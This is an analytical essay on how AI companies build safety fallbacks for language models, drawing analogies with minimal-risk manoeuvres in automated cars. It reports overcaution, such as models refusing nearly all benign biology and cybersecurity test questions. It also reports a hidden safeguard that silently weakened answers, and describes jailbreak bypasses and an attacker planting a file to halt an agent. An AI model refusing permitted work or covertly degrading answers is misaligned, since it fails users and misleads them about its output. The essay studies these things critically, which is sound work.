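A filter can also fail because it has too little computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. Such a filter is normally much faster than the model it protects, because a slower one would cost about as much to run as the model. The paper's main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Producing these harmful prompts takes about as little effort as producing the innocent ones.

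The theorem relies on the cryptographic assumption that people can make puzzles that are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. Roughly speaking, the model has enough time to do this computation and the filter doesn't.

This limit differs from the one on the server question because the harmful prompts in the theorem contain something that the innocent ones lack. The model can find it, and in principle so could a filter with enough computing time. In the server question, the administrator and the intruder send identical messages, so no amount of computation can separate them. A company could deal with the theorem's limit by paying for a slower, more powerful filter, but to tell the administrator from the intruder it would need more information, such as whether the owner consented.

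Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that any company sells one. But they argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum network, in which thieves took more than $60 million by using a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case.

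They conclude that outside filters can't guarantee safety and that good judgement has to be part of the model. This seems a fair reason not to rely on prompt filters alone, but even a model with excellent judgement would receive the same server question from both people.

### The classifier Anthropic retrained

The US government knew of the Amazon researchers' bypass by 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. In one case, the model had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw it had found. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration, so the researchers had gained little they couldn't have got elsewhere.

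By 30 June, Anthropic had retrained the classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says they considered both extremely strong.

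The 99% figure corresponds to the last row of the spam table, where the defender already knows what the attacker will do. It is good evidence that a company can close a known gap within weeks, but it doesn't estimate how often the classifier will stop an unreported technique. The Amazon researchers' findings also reached the people who could fix the problem, whereas a criminal with the same technique would probably have kept it secret.

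Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter raised fewer false alarms than the original, but Anthropic's new classifier raises more. This is probably because Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter with exact knowledge of how spammers would edit their messages, while Anthropic has to block a wider range of inputs because attackers could vary their technique.

The safeguards were already blocking harmless requests before the retraining. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, it rerouted 100% of the prompts. Retraining can also reduce such blocks, as it did for biology later that summer.

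### Making attacks more expensive

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It says it aims to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce" and to limit the damage they do.

This is a reasonable aim because a higher cost can restore some of a signal's value. In the account-age example, suppose an older account cost malicious requesters between $0 and $200 instead of between $0 and $100. If an answer were worth $75 to them, 50% of them would have older accounts instead of 80%, and the likelihood ratio would improve from 1 to about 0.63.

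Attackers can also share the cost. If one person spends $10,000 on finding a bypass and 1,000 others use it, that is about $10 each. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a higher score to techniques that are easy to obtain and easy to turn into an attack. The scale has five levels, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

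A company can respond by retraining its classifiers before a technique spreads, but only if it knows about the technique. Anthropic now invites security researchers to report possible bypasses through the platform HackerOne and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it has promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms how serious they are.

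The wide safety margin limits the damage from some of the others. Like the school that asks for 150 books, Anthropic sets its boundary further out than it would need to if nobody tried to get around it, so honest users get extra refusals.

Layered checks can also make evasion harder, because someone who gets past the classifiers still has to get past Anthropic's other safeguards. If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts independently, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The real success rate is probably higher, because layers that process the same text are likely to fail on some of the same attempts.

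An advantage of later investigation is that attackers don't immediately find out whether they have avoided it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it.

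At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how often the method was right about anyone's intent. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

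The model assesses its own conversations, so the check avoids the situation that Ball and colleagues' theorem covers, in which the filter is much weaker than the model. The method would still be a poor defence against the kind of model in their proof, because a model that can't be trusted to answer safely can't be trusted to assess itself either.

None of these measures makes it harder for an intruder to ask the server question, because the question already looks exactly like an administrator's. If the same person goes on to ask about hundreds of servers, a reviewer investigating the account might still notice the pattern and close it, but the intruder would already have the earlier answers.

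## Detecting a domain exit and choosing a fallback

An AI company has to respond to a suspicious request long before anyone can investigate the account that sent it. Carmakers plan for a similar situation, in which a car may have left its operating domain but is still moving. The car's response is called its fallback, which usually aims to reach a minimal risk condition.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes SAE J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or a driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The best way to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might pull onto the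 hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor, which might halt at once.

### From a warning to a standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the whole sequence for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed on motorway-like roads while the driver stays in the seat.

1. The car detects that it needs to hand over control. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which types of situation will trigger this. Some, such as a motorway exit, are predictable when the driver turns the system on. Others, such as roadworks or bad weather, come up on the way.
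2. The car asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It keeps driving in the meantime and makes the demand more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin immediately.
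4. The car comes to a standstill and the system switches off. The car can't move away without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car that kept its speed for ten seconds and then braked at that rate would travel about 520 metres before stopping. The car has to be able to stop before a predictable event such as an exit even if the driver never responds, so at that speed the warning would have to start about half a kilometre away.

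The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds.

A system with a weak fallback has a narrower operating domain. For example, under the United Nations regulation, a manufacturer can set a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre to reach a better stopping place.

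A system can leave its domain without conditions becoming more dangerous. In an ISO/SAE (2021) example, a system designed for traffic jams has to hand over when the traffic clears. It has to do so because a system that can drive may still be unable to perform the fallback in every situation that requires it, as Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains. Fully driverless cars may have nobody on board to take over. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for these cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

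### When stopping causes harm

A stopped car can still block the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car in Austin, Texas, that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a neighbourhood with narrow streets and couldn't clear the road. The researchers want vehicles to understand instructions from people such as police officers and to accept remote guidance, so that they can do more than stop when they can't interpret a situation.

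Engineers therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. Stopping this way was unsafe under the simulation's assumptions.

A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the condition a system can attain from the condition people should expect of it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors. Stopping in the lane may then be the best condition the driving system can attain, but the rest of the car still works and could have reached the shoulder, so the system has failed to meet the expected condition. Without this distinction, any system that reliably stopped somewhere would meet the standard by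 definition.

The same distinction is useful for language models. If a classifier can't tell an incident responder from an intruder, refusing both may be the best the company can do at the time. But refusing the responder is still a failure, because someone who knew them would have helped.

### The sequence for a language model

Detection usually starts with a safeguard classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe on Claude Opus 5 that checks every request by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. Running this slower check only on flagged exchanges saves computation.

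| Step | Car under Regulation 157 | Language model with safeguard classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an exit | Sensors check road, weather and vehicle conditions | Classifiers check content, which is at best a proxy for intent |
| Warning time | Ten seconds or more, unless there is a severe failure | Often none, because one message can contain the whole request |
| Taking over | A driver whose availability the car has checked | The requester, a weaker model or a human reviewer |
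| If nobody takes over | The car brakes to a standstill | The system withholds the answer |
| Starting again | After the driver restarts the engine | Often immediately, with an edited message |

The most important difference is who takes over. A driver wants to avoid a crash and usually has information that the car lacks. A requester also has information that the model lacks, but may want the outcome that the company is trying to prevent.

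This limits the usefulness of a clarifying question, the fallback most like the car's request for help. If the server question is vague, a model can usefully ask which software the server runs. Asking why the person wants to know helps much only if the model asks for something an intruder would find hard to supply, since an intruder can invent a reason.

Refusing avoids relying on the requester's word, but it gives the administrator no help. Switching to a weaker model gives both people some help while limiting what either can do with it. Pausing keeps the conversation open until the requester changes the message or chooses another model, so the person under suspicion decides what happens next.

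Human review resembles remote assistance for driverless cars, in which an operator advises a stuck vehicle. Reviewers may be able to see the account's history, but the server question itself gives them no more information than it gives a classifier, and the requester has to wait. Review therefore seems better suited to investigating accounts than to deciding on single requests.

Suspending an account stops all its later requests, so it is the most severe of these fallbacks for a legitimate user, but an intruder with a free account can open another. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone was a far broader suspension, and most of the people it cut off were not suspected of anything.

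### How Claude switches models

Anthropic's main fallback for its strongest public models is to have a weaker model answer, and "fallback" in its documents usually means this switch. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe four kinds of classifier. The table shows where each kind sends a flagged request.

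| What the classifier looks for | From a Fable model | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

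The last category has no weaker substitute because competitors can use a model's reasoning to train their own models. Claude won't repeat its reasoning word for word, but a user can still ask why it did something. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also planned to send Opus 4.8 any requests that seemed to be attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities.

The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. They might flag an administrator who attaches a log full of an attacker's commands but miss an intruder who asks a short question with no context.

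Anthropic's apps rerun a flagged request on the weaker model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation. The weaker model also has safeguards, so it may block the request.

If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and retry or send it to a weaker model themselves. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up switching. Until they do, a flagged request returns a reason for stopping, but the API still marks the exchange as technically successful, so a carelessly written program could mistake the response for a finished answer.

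Anthropic says that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. There is also a good safety argument for switching to Opus 4.8. Anyone could have asked it the question directly, so its answer gives an intruder little they couldn't already get, even if Anthropic doesn't know who is asking. This argument may be weaker if the conversation already contains useful work by Fable, because Opus can then build on it.

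### How often it happens

At the June 2026 launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. In August, Anthropic reported an 85% fall, but only in switches related to biology.

Anthropic didn't report what share of switches involved biology, so the 85% cut in biology switches can't be converted into a new overall rate. If biology had accounted for half of a 5% switching rate, for example, the cut would have lowered the total to about 2.9%.

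The 5% figure is also an average over sessions, and some users see far more switches than others. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays may never see one, while a security tester may see them all day. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reports that the model refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions in June. The average is a very poor guide to how often people who ask such questions for work will see a switch.

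### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's original safeguard on advanced AI development was the exception to this visible switching, because it weakened some answers without notifying the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. It covered requests such as help with building the infrastructure to train large models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

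Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in this way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

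Anthropic defended its original choice to hide the safeguard by saying that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms. The company nevertheless said that this had been the wrong trade-off.

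The argument about probing is sound. An attacker who is notified that Claude has switched models learns that the last attempt crossed the boundary, and after enough of these notices can work out where the boundary is. If the answer gets worse without a notice, the attacker has to judge its quality, which is difficult for someone who needed help in the first place.

But honest users have the same difficulty. A researcher who gets a weakened answer without being told may build on it for weeks, whereas a visible refusal would have let them look for help elsewhere. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company loses its best source of corrections.

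A hidden safeguard also affects users whose requests never trigger it, because once they know that a model sometimes gives poor answers on purpose, they have reason to wonder whether any poor answer was deliberate. Drivers would have the same problem with a car that drove worse outside its domain without warning. The United Nations regulation requires the car to signal the driver both when it needs help and when it begins to stop.

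Making the safeguard visible settled only part of the dispute. Howard objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, and Willison wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this category of request altogether.

### Testing a model that may hand over

Switching between models makes evaluation hard even when the switch is visible. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded switches in a separate log rather than in the answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to search those logs to find out which model had done the work.

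Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the scores were 93.2% and 55.6%, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5 had refused them. Nobody was asking these questions in order to cause harm.

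The higher score is closer to what a user of Anthropic's apps would have experienced, while the lower one applies to a developer who hadn't set up switching. Neither measures what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers, which matters for judging the damage a successful jailbreak could cause. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, after which the published scores may no longer apply.

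The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have covered its private questions. The stored data helps Anthropic look back and find attacks spread over many requests, but the rule also made independent testing harder.

### Is refusal a safe state?

The following invented figures show how much the choice of fallback depends on assuming that refusal is as safe for a language model as parking is for a self-driving car. A full answer is worth 10 units to a legitimate requester, and a weaker model's answer is worth 8. A malicious requester does a tenth as much harm with the weaker answer as with the full one. One request in 10,000 is malicious, and refusal does no harm. The last three columns give the average net benefit per request.

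| Harm if a malicious requester gets the full answer | Full answer | Weaker model | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −90.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Each response is best in one row. Suppose that a legitimate requester who gets no help loses 5 units because the problem gets worse. Refusal then scores −5 in every row, and the weaker model becomes the best choice even in the last row. Refusal looks safe in the table mainly because the calculation left out the harm to people who needed an answer.

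That omission can be large for a defender in the middle of an incident. Suppose an administrator discovers an intruder moving through the company's network and asks for code to test which other servers have the same flaw. The request resembles exploit writing, so a classifier may well flag it, and Opus 4.8 may block it too. The administrator could apply for verified access, but Anthropic aims to decide within two days even for the lowest tier, and the intruder already has working tools. Refusing helps the attacker, much as the vehicle in Austin obstructed emergency responders when it stopped safely.

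The administrator could have avoided some of this by getting verified before the incident. A car likewise checks that its driver is available while it is still driving normally. Early verification works for a company with a security team, but a small charity that has never thought about verified access will probably find out about it only when its request is refused.

An urgent medical question needs a different kind of fallback. Suppose a parent asks how dangerous a pesticide is because a child has just swallowed some. The question could trigger Fable 5's biology classifier, which still covers toxicology. Switching to Opus 5 works well here if Opus promptly gives sound advice. A refusal with no further information could delay the child's treatment.

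A refusal that tells the parent to call emergency services or a poison centre could be better than a detailed answer, because a professional can ask about the child and send help. This fallback is the closest to a good handover in a car, because someone competent takes over. The parent may still need simple instructions while waiting, so the company shouldn't withhold all other help just because it has given a phone number.

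The third case is an agent that has to stop halfway through a change. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new database. It has locked the old one and copied half the records when it opens a file containing malicious code, and a classifier blocks the next step. If the agent stops there, neither database is usable. An attacker who knew about the classifier might plant such a file to make the agent stop.

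Switching models lets the work continue, but the weaker model has to finish a plan it didn't make. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes such switches in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The agents passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 worked on alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards sent work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed solely to switching.

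Brettin and colleagues propose a better principle for such cases, which is to allow remote operation only where a dedicated system can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection fails. Their example is a car that requests guidance from a remote operator when it reaches a construction site it can't handle. If the connection then fails, the car is already outside the domain of its own driving system and may have no safe way to stop.

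The equivalent rule for the agent would be to start a change only if it can stop at any step without leaving the system broken. It could keep the old database running until the new one passes a test, or make a backup and check that it works. Some steps, such as emailing every customer, cannot be undone. The company should run its checks before those steps, when refusing still does little harm.

### What carries over from the car

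Several properties of a minimal risk condition are worth copying. A company can plan its fallbacks before release, tell users when one begins, and choose one that fits the circumstances. It can also limit a model to tasks that have an acceptable fallback, which would rule out some agent work even when everyone's intentions are good.

A refusal is a much less stable fallback than a stopped car. The car stays stopped until a person restarts it, whereas someone who meets a refusal can edit the message or open a new conversation. Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that can keep trying for 400 turns, restarting and rewinding whenever the system blocks it. The company now charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive but doesn't prevent them. Some honest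 users also pay for refusals, although Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with the fewest false alarms.

The other difference is that stopping a car ends the danger from its own movement, while stopping a model doesn't remove what it has already written. Claude's classifiers can interrupt an answer partway through, but by then the user may have read or copied the part already shown. A company could check each answer in full before sending it, but everyone would have to wait, and this would still do nothing about earlier answers that looked harmless when it sent them.

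Closing the intruder's account later doesn't recall the answer either, although the stored conversation may help investigators to warn the server's owner.

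## Drawing the boundary without intent

A company has good reason to inspect an answer before sending it, because nobody can take it back once someone has read it. If the answer would be acceptable whoever received it, the company doesn't need to know why the user asked. The argument about identical messages then doesn't apply, because it assumed that the right response to a message depends on who sent it. The best response to the server question still depends on the sender, since the administrator would benefit from a full answer, but a less complete answer may be acceptable for both people.

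A company can base this kind of boundary on the content of the answer, on how much the answer adds to what people can already do, or on a particular job with known users. Safe completions, a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is a well-documented attempt to base the boundary on content.

### Two questions about fireworks

OpenAI's earlier method, refusal training, taught models to sort prompts into those to answer fully and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the method's weakness with two prompts about remotely igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The first, which reads like an engineering exercise, asks for electrical specifications and the chance of a misfire. The second asks for the same information but begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

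OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered the first prompt in full, with calculations and a list of parts, but refused the second in one sentence. Yet *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* notes that a question like this could come from someone preparing a Fourth of July display, working on a school project or building explosives. o3 was reacting to how malicious the prompt sounded, so changing the tone was enough to get the information.

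According to the paper, refusal training concentrates on when to refuse and teaches a model little about what makes an answer unsafe. It also left OpenAI's policy researchers to choose, in fields such as virology, between having the model refuse nearly everything and risking it giving out dangerous details.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld the specifications even when the prompt read like an exercise. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without the numbers. The safe completion in this example was in effect a refusal with useful referrals. A professional could probably finish the job with that help, but a student solving a physics problem would still lack the answer.

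### How the training works

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses:

1. OpenAI assigns each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. Each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe.
2. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the specification. It chooses between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.
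3. A second model, acting as a judge, removes examples with unsafe answers.
4. OpenAI trains the new model on the original prompt, the recorded reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the specification. The new model therefore has to learn to apply the policy without being shown it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. The reward is:

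*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *s* is a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance). The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The table applies the formula to the fireworks prompt with invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
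|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Standards, data sheets and a blank template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The third response scores much higher than a bare refusal, which is the purpose of the method, but the fourth scores slightly higher than the third. The paper's stated aim is strict adherence to the safety policy, but multiplying the two scores allows some extra helpfulness to make up for a mild violation. Preventing this requires a safety score that falls steeply as soon as an answer violates the policy.

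The formula has no term for the requester's intent. But the models that assign the scores read the prompt as well as the answer, so an alarming tone in the prompt could still influence them.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. An answer can do this through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not highly actionable help with stealing a car.

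### What changed in the results

OpenAI compared the two methods in two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, the models resembled the smaller o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two released products that differed in many ways. Automated graders scored four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT traffic.

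GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts but left it about the same on malicious ones. Much of GPT-5's gain on malicious prompts may therefore come from its other improvements.

People also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly without knowing anything about OpenAI's policy, since the company didn't show it to them.

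| Human judgement | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which this model was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than o3's, which is valuable because the boundary will sometimes fail. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to carry moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

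These results are good evidence that safe completions improve answers to ambiguous prompts. They can't show whether fewer malicious people got what they wanted, because the paper's intent labels describe only the wording of each prompt.

Outside tests have been less favourable. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read both images and text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, but the average was only 7.9%. *OpenSafeIntent* found that general answers can also be unsafe. The models it tested stayed safe across all versions of a task less often when asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when asked to write a plan or procedure. A content rule aimed mainly at step-by-step instructions could miss some of these failures.

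### Safe completions after GPT-5

OpenAI kept the approach in later models. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. By September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was using "safe completion rate" as the main measure on difficult conversations. This is the rate at which the model's response and actions don't violate policy, so a bare refusal passes, and OpenAI tests for needless refusals separately.

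In biology, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.970 for safety on dual-use prompts, up from 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI now also tests "agentic safe completions", which cover what a model does with its tools as well as what it writes.

Trained behaviour can disappear between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested without its outside classifiers, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, which is a good reason not to rely on the model's training alone.

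The boundary is also no longer the same for every user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally help with. The boundary is looser for people with verified access. OpenAI still judges the content of each answer, but the content it permits depends partly on what it believes about the user.

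### When the dangerous detail is the useful part

The case for ignoring intent depends on a company being able to remove the dangerous parts of an answer and still leave it useful. This works well for a parent who asks about the tactics of people who prey on children. The parent needs to recognise warning signs and talk to the child, and wouldn't be helped by a detailed account of how predators avoid being caught.

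It works much less well for a security tester. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of them with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the first tier of verified access. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The tester needs a working demonstration to know which flaws to fix first, and an intruder can use the same demonstration to break in, so a safer version that doesn't work is useless to both.

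OpenAI built a separate route for testers instead of keeping one boundary for everyone and accepting that testers would be refused help. This suggests that content rules alone hindered legitimate users in this field too much.

### Acceptable answers that add up

A limit on each answer doesn't limit the harm from a series of them. If each answer is allowed to take an intruder 5% of the way to a break-in, 20 answers might take them all the way. The same problem arises when people build harmful projects from ordinary requests. OpenAI includes this among the cybersecurity threats it considers, and it assesses risk for whole operations and campaigns because users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

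Linking questions from different accounts means guessing that the same person, or at least the same plan, is behind them. A company that does this is still inferring intent, though with better evidence than a single message provides.

In biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single bad answer, because it expects that someone trying to cause severe harm with a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages. Refusals, blocks and account bans would therefore have many chances to interrupt the project. This seems reasonable for laboratory work that takes months, but it is less reassuring for the server question, where the intruder may need only one useful answer.

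### The worst plausible recipient

If an answer has to be acceptable whoever receives it, the company has to base the permitted level of detail on the most dangerous person likely to ask. The table assigns invented values to three possible answers to the server question. The last two columns show the average net benefit per request at two base rates.

| Answer | Value to a legitimate requester | Harm from a malicious requester | One malicious request in 10,000 | One in 1,000,000 |
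|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice on updates | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| How to check for known flaws | 7 | 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| A working exploit | 10 | 50,000 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

A company that allows no answer that could do more than 10 units of harm will give everybody general advice. It doesn't need to know the base rate, but every administrator gets 3 units of value instead of a possible 7 or 10. A company that chooses the answer with the best average result will explain how to check for flaws at the higher base rate and provide exploits at the lower one. That rule serves administrators better, but it depends on the base rate, which is poorly measured.

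Even the strict rule involves a judgement about intent. A criminal with enough skill and determination could find some use for almost any answer, so a company that took "whoever receives it" literally would allow very few answers. It has to decide which malicious people are plausible enough to plan for, which means roughly estimating how often they ask.

OpenAI's policy also makes an explicit exception for intent. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to help, even with general information that the policy otherwise allows. This is sensible because an admission of bad intent is strong evidence. But if the information were harmless no matter who had it, there would be little safety reason to withhold it from this person. The exception suggests that the policy treats the information as acceptable based on who usually asks for it.

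### What an answer adds

Another kind of boundary depends on how much an answer adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic applies this when it lets Fable 5 look for flaws that other widely available models can find. In its threat models for biology, OpenAI looks for "meaningful counterfactual uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone toward causing harm. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort required. When its safeguards block a prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI lets users easily retry it on a less capable model.

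As with Claude's switches to weaker models, the reasoning is that a refusal protects nobody if the intruder can get the same help elsewhere. A company can test this boundary by giving the same task to other models and tools.

However, how much an answer adds depends on who receives it. OpenAI's biology thresholds distinguish a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one. A clear introduction might help the novice a great deal and the expert not at all, while one troubleshooting tip might do the reverse. The company therefore has to imagine particular malicious people and estimate what they already know. It also has to consider the time a model saves, because doing a day's work in a minute helps an intruder even if every fact in the answer is public.

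The comparison can also drift over time. Suppose each company allows whatever its competitors' models can already do, plus a small amount that it considers negligible. After ten rounds, the models may offer far more than any company would have allowed at the start. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do without any AI model, would avoid this but would block answers that are now easy to get.

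### Narrow jobs and known users

The third option is to restrict the deployment. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues, like Khlaaf, that hazards are much easier to predict for a system with a specific function than for a general-purpose model. A specific function also makes some abilities unnecessary. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to query its underlying language model about chemical weapons or hacking, and its makers should ensure that it can't.

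Limiting a model to one topic removes hazards unrelated to its job but leaves those that come with it. A medical adviser has to discuss dangerous doses, and some people who ask about them will want to hurt someone. Specialising in a sensitive field can even concentrate these hazards. Limiting a model to biology, for example, would do little to exclude dual-use questions about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model whose safeguards include trust-based access as well as limits on the model's behaviour.

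A narrow job is also not enough if anyone can use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft designed for casual conversation. Malicious users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this, since malicious human behaviour in similar settings is a good guide to what will happen.

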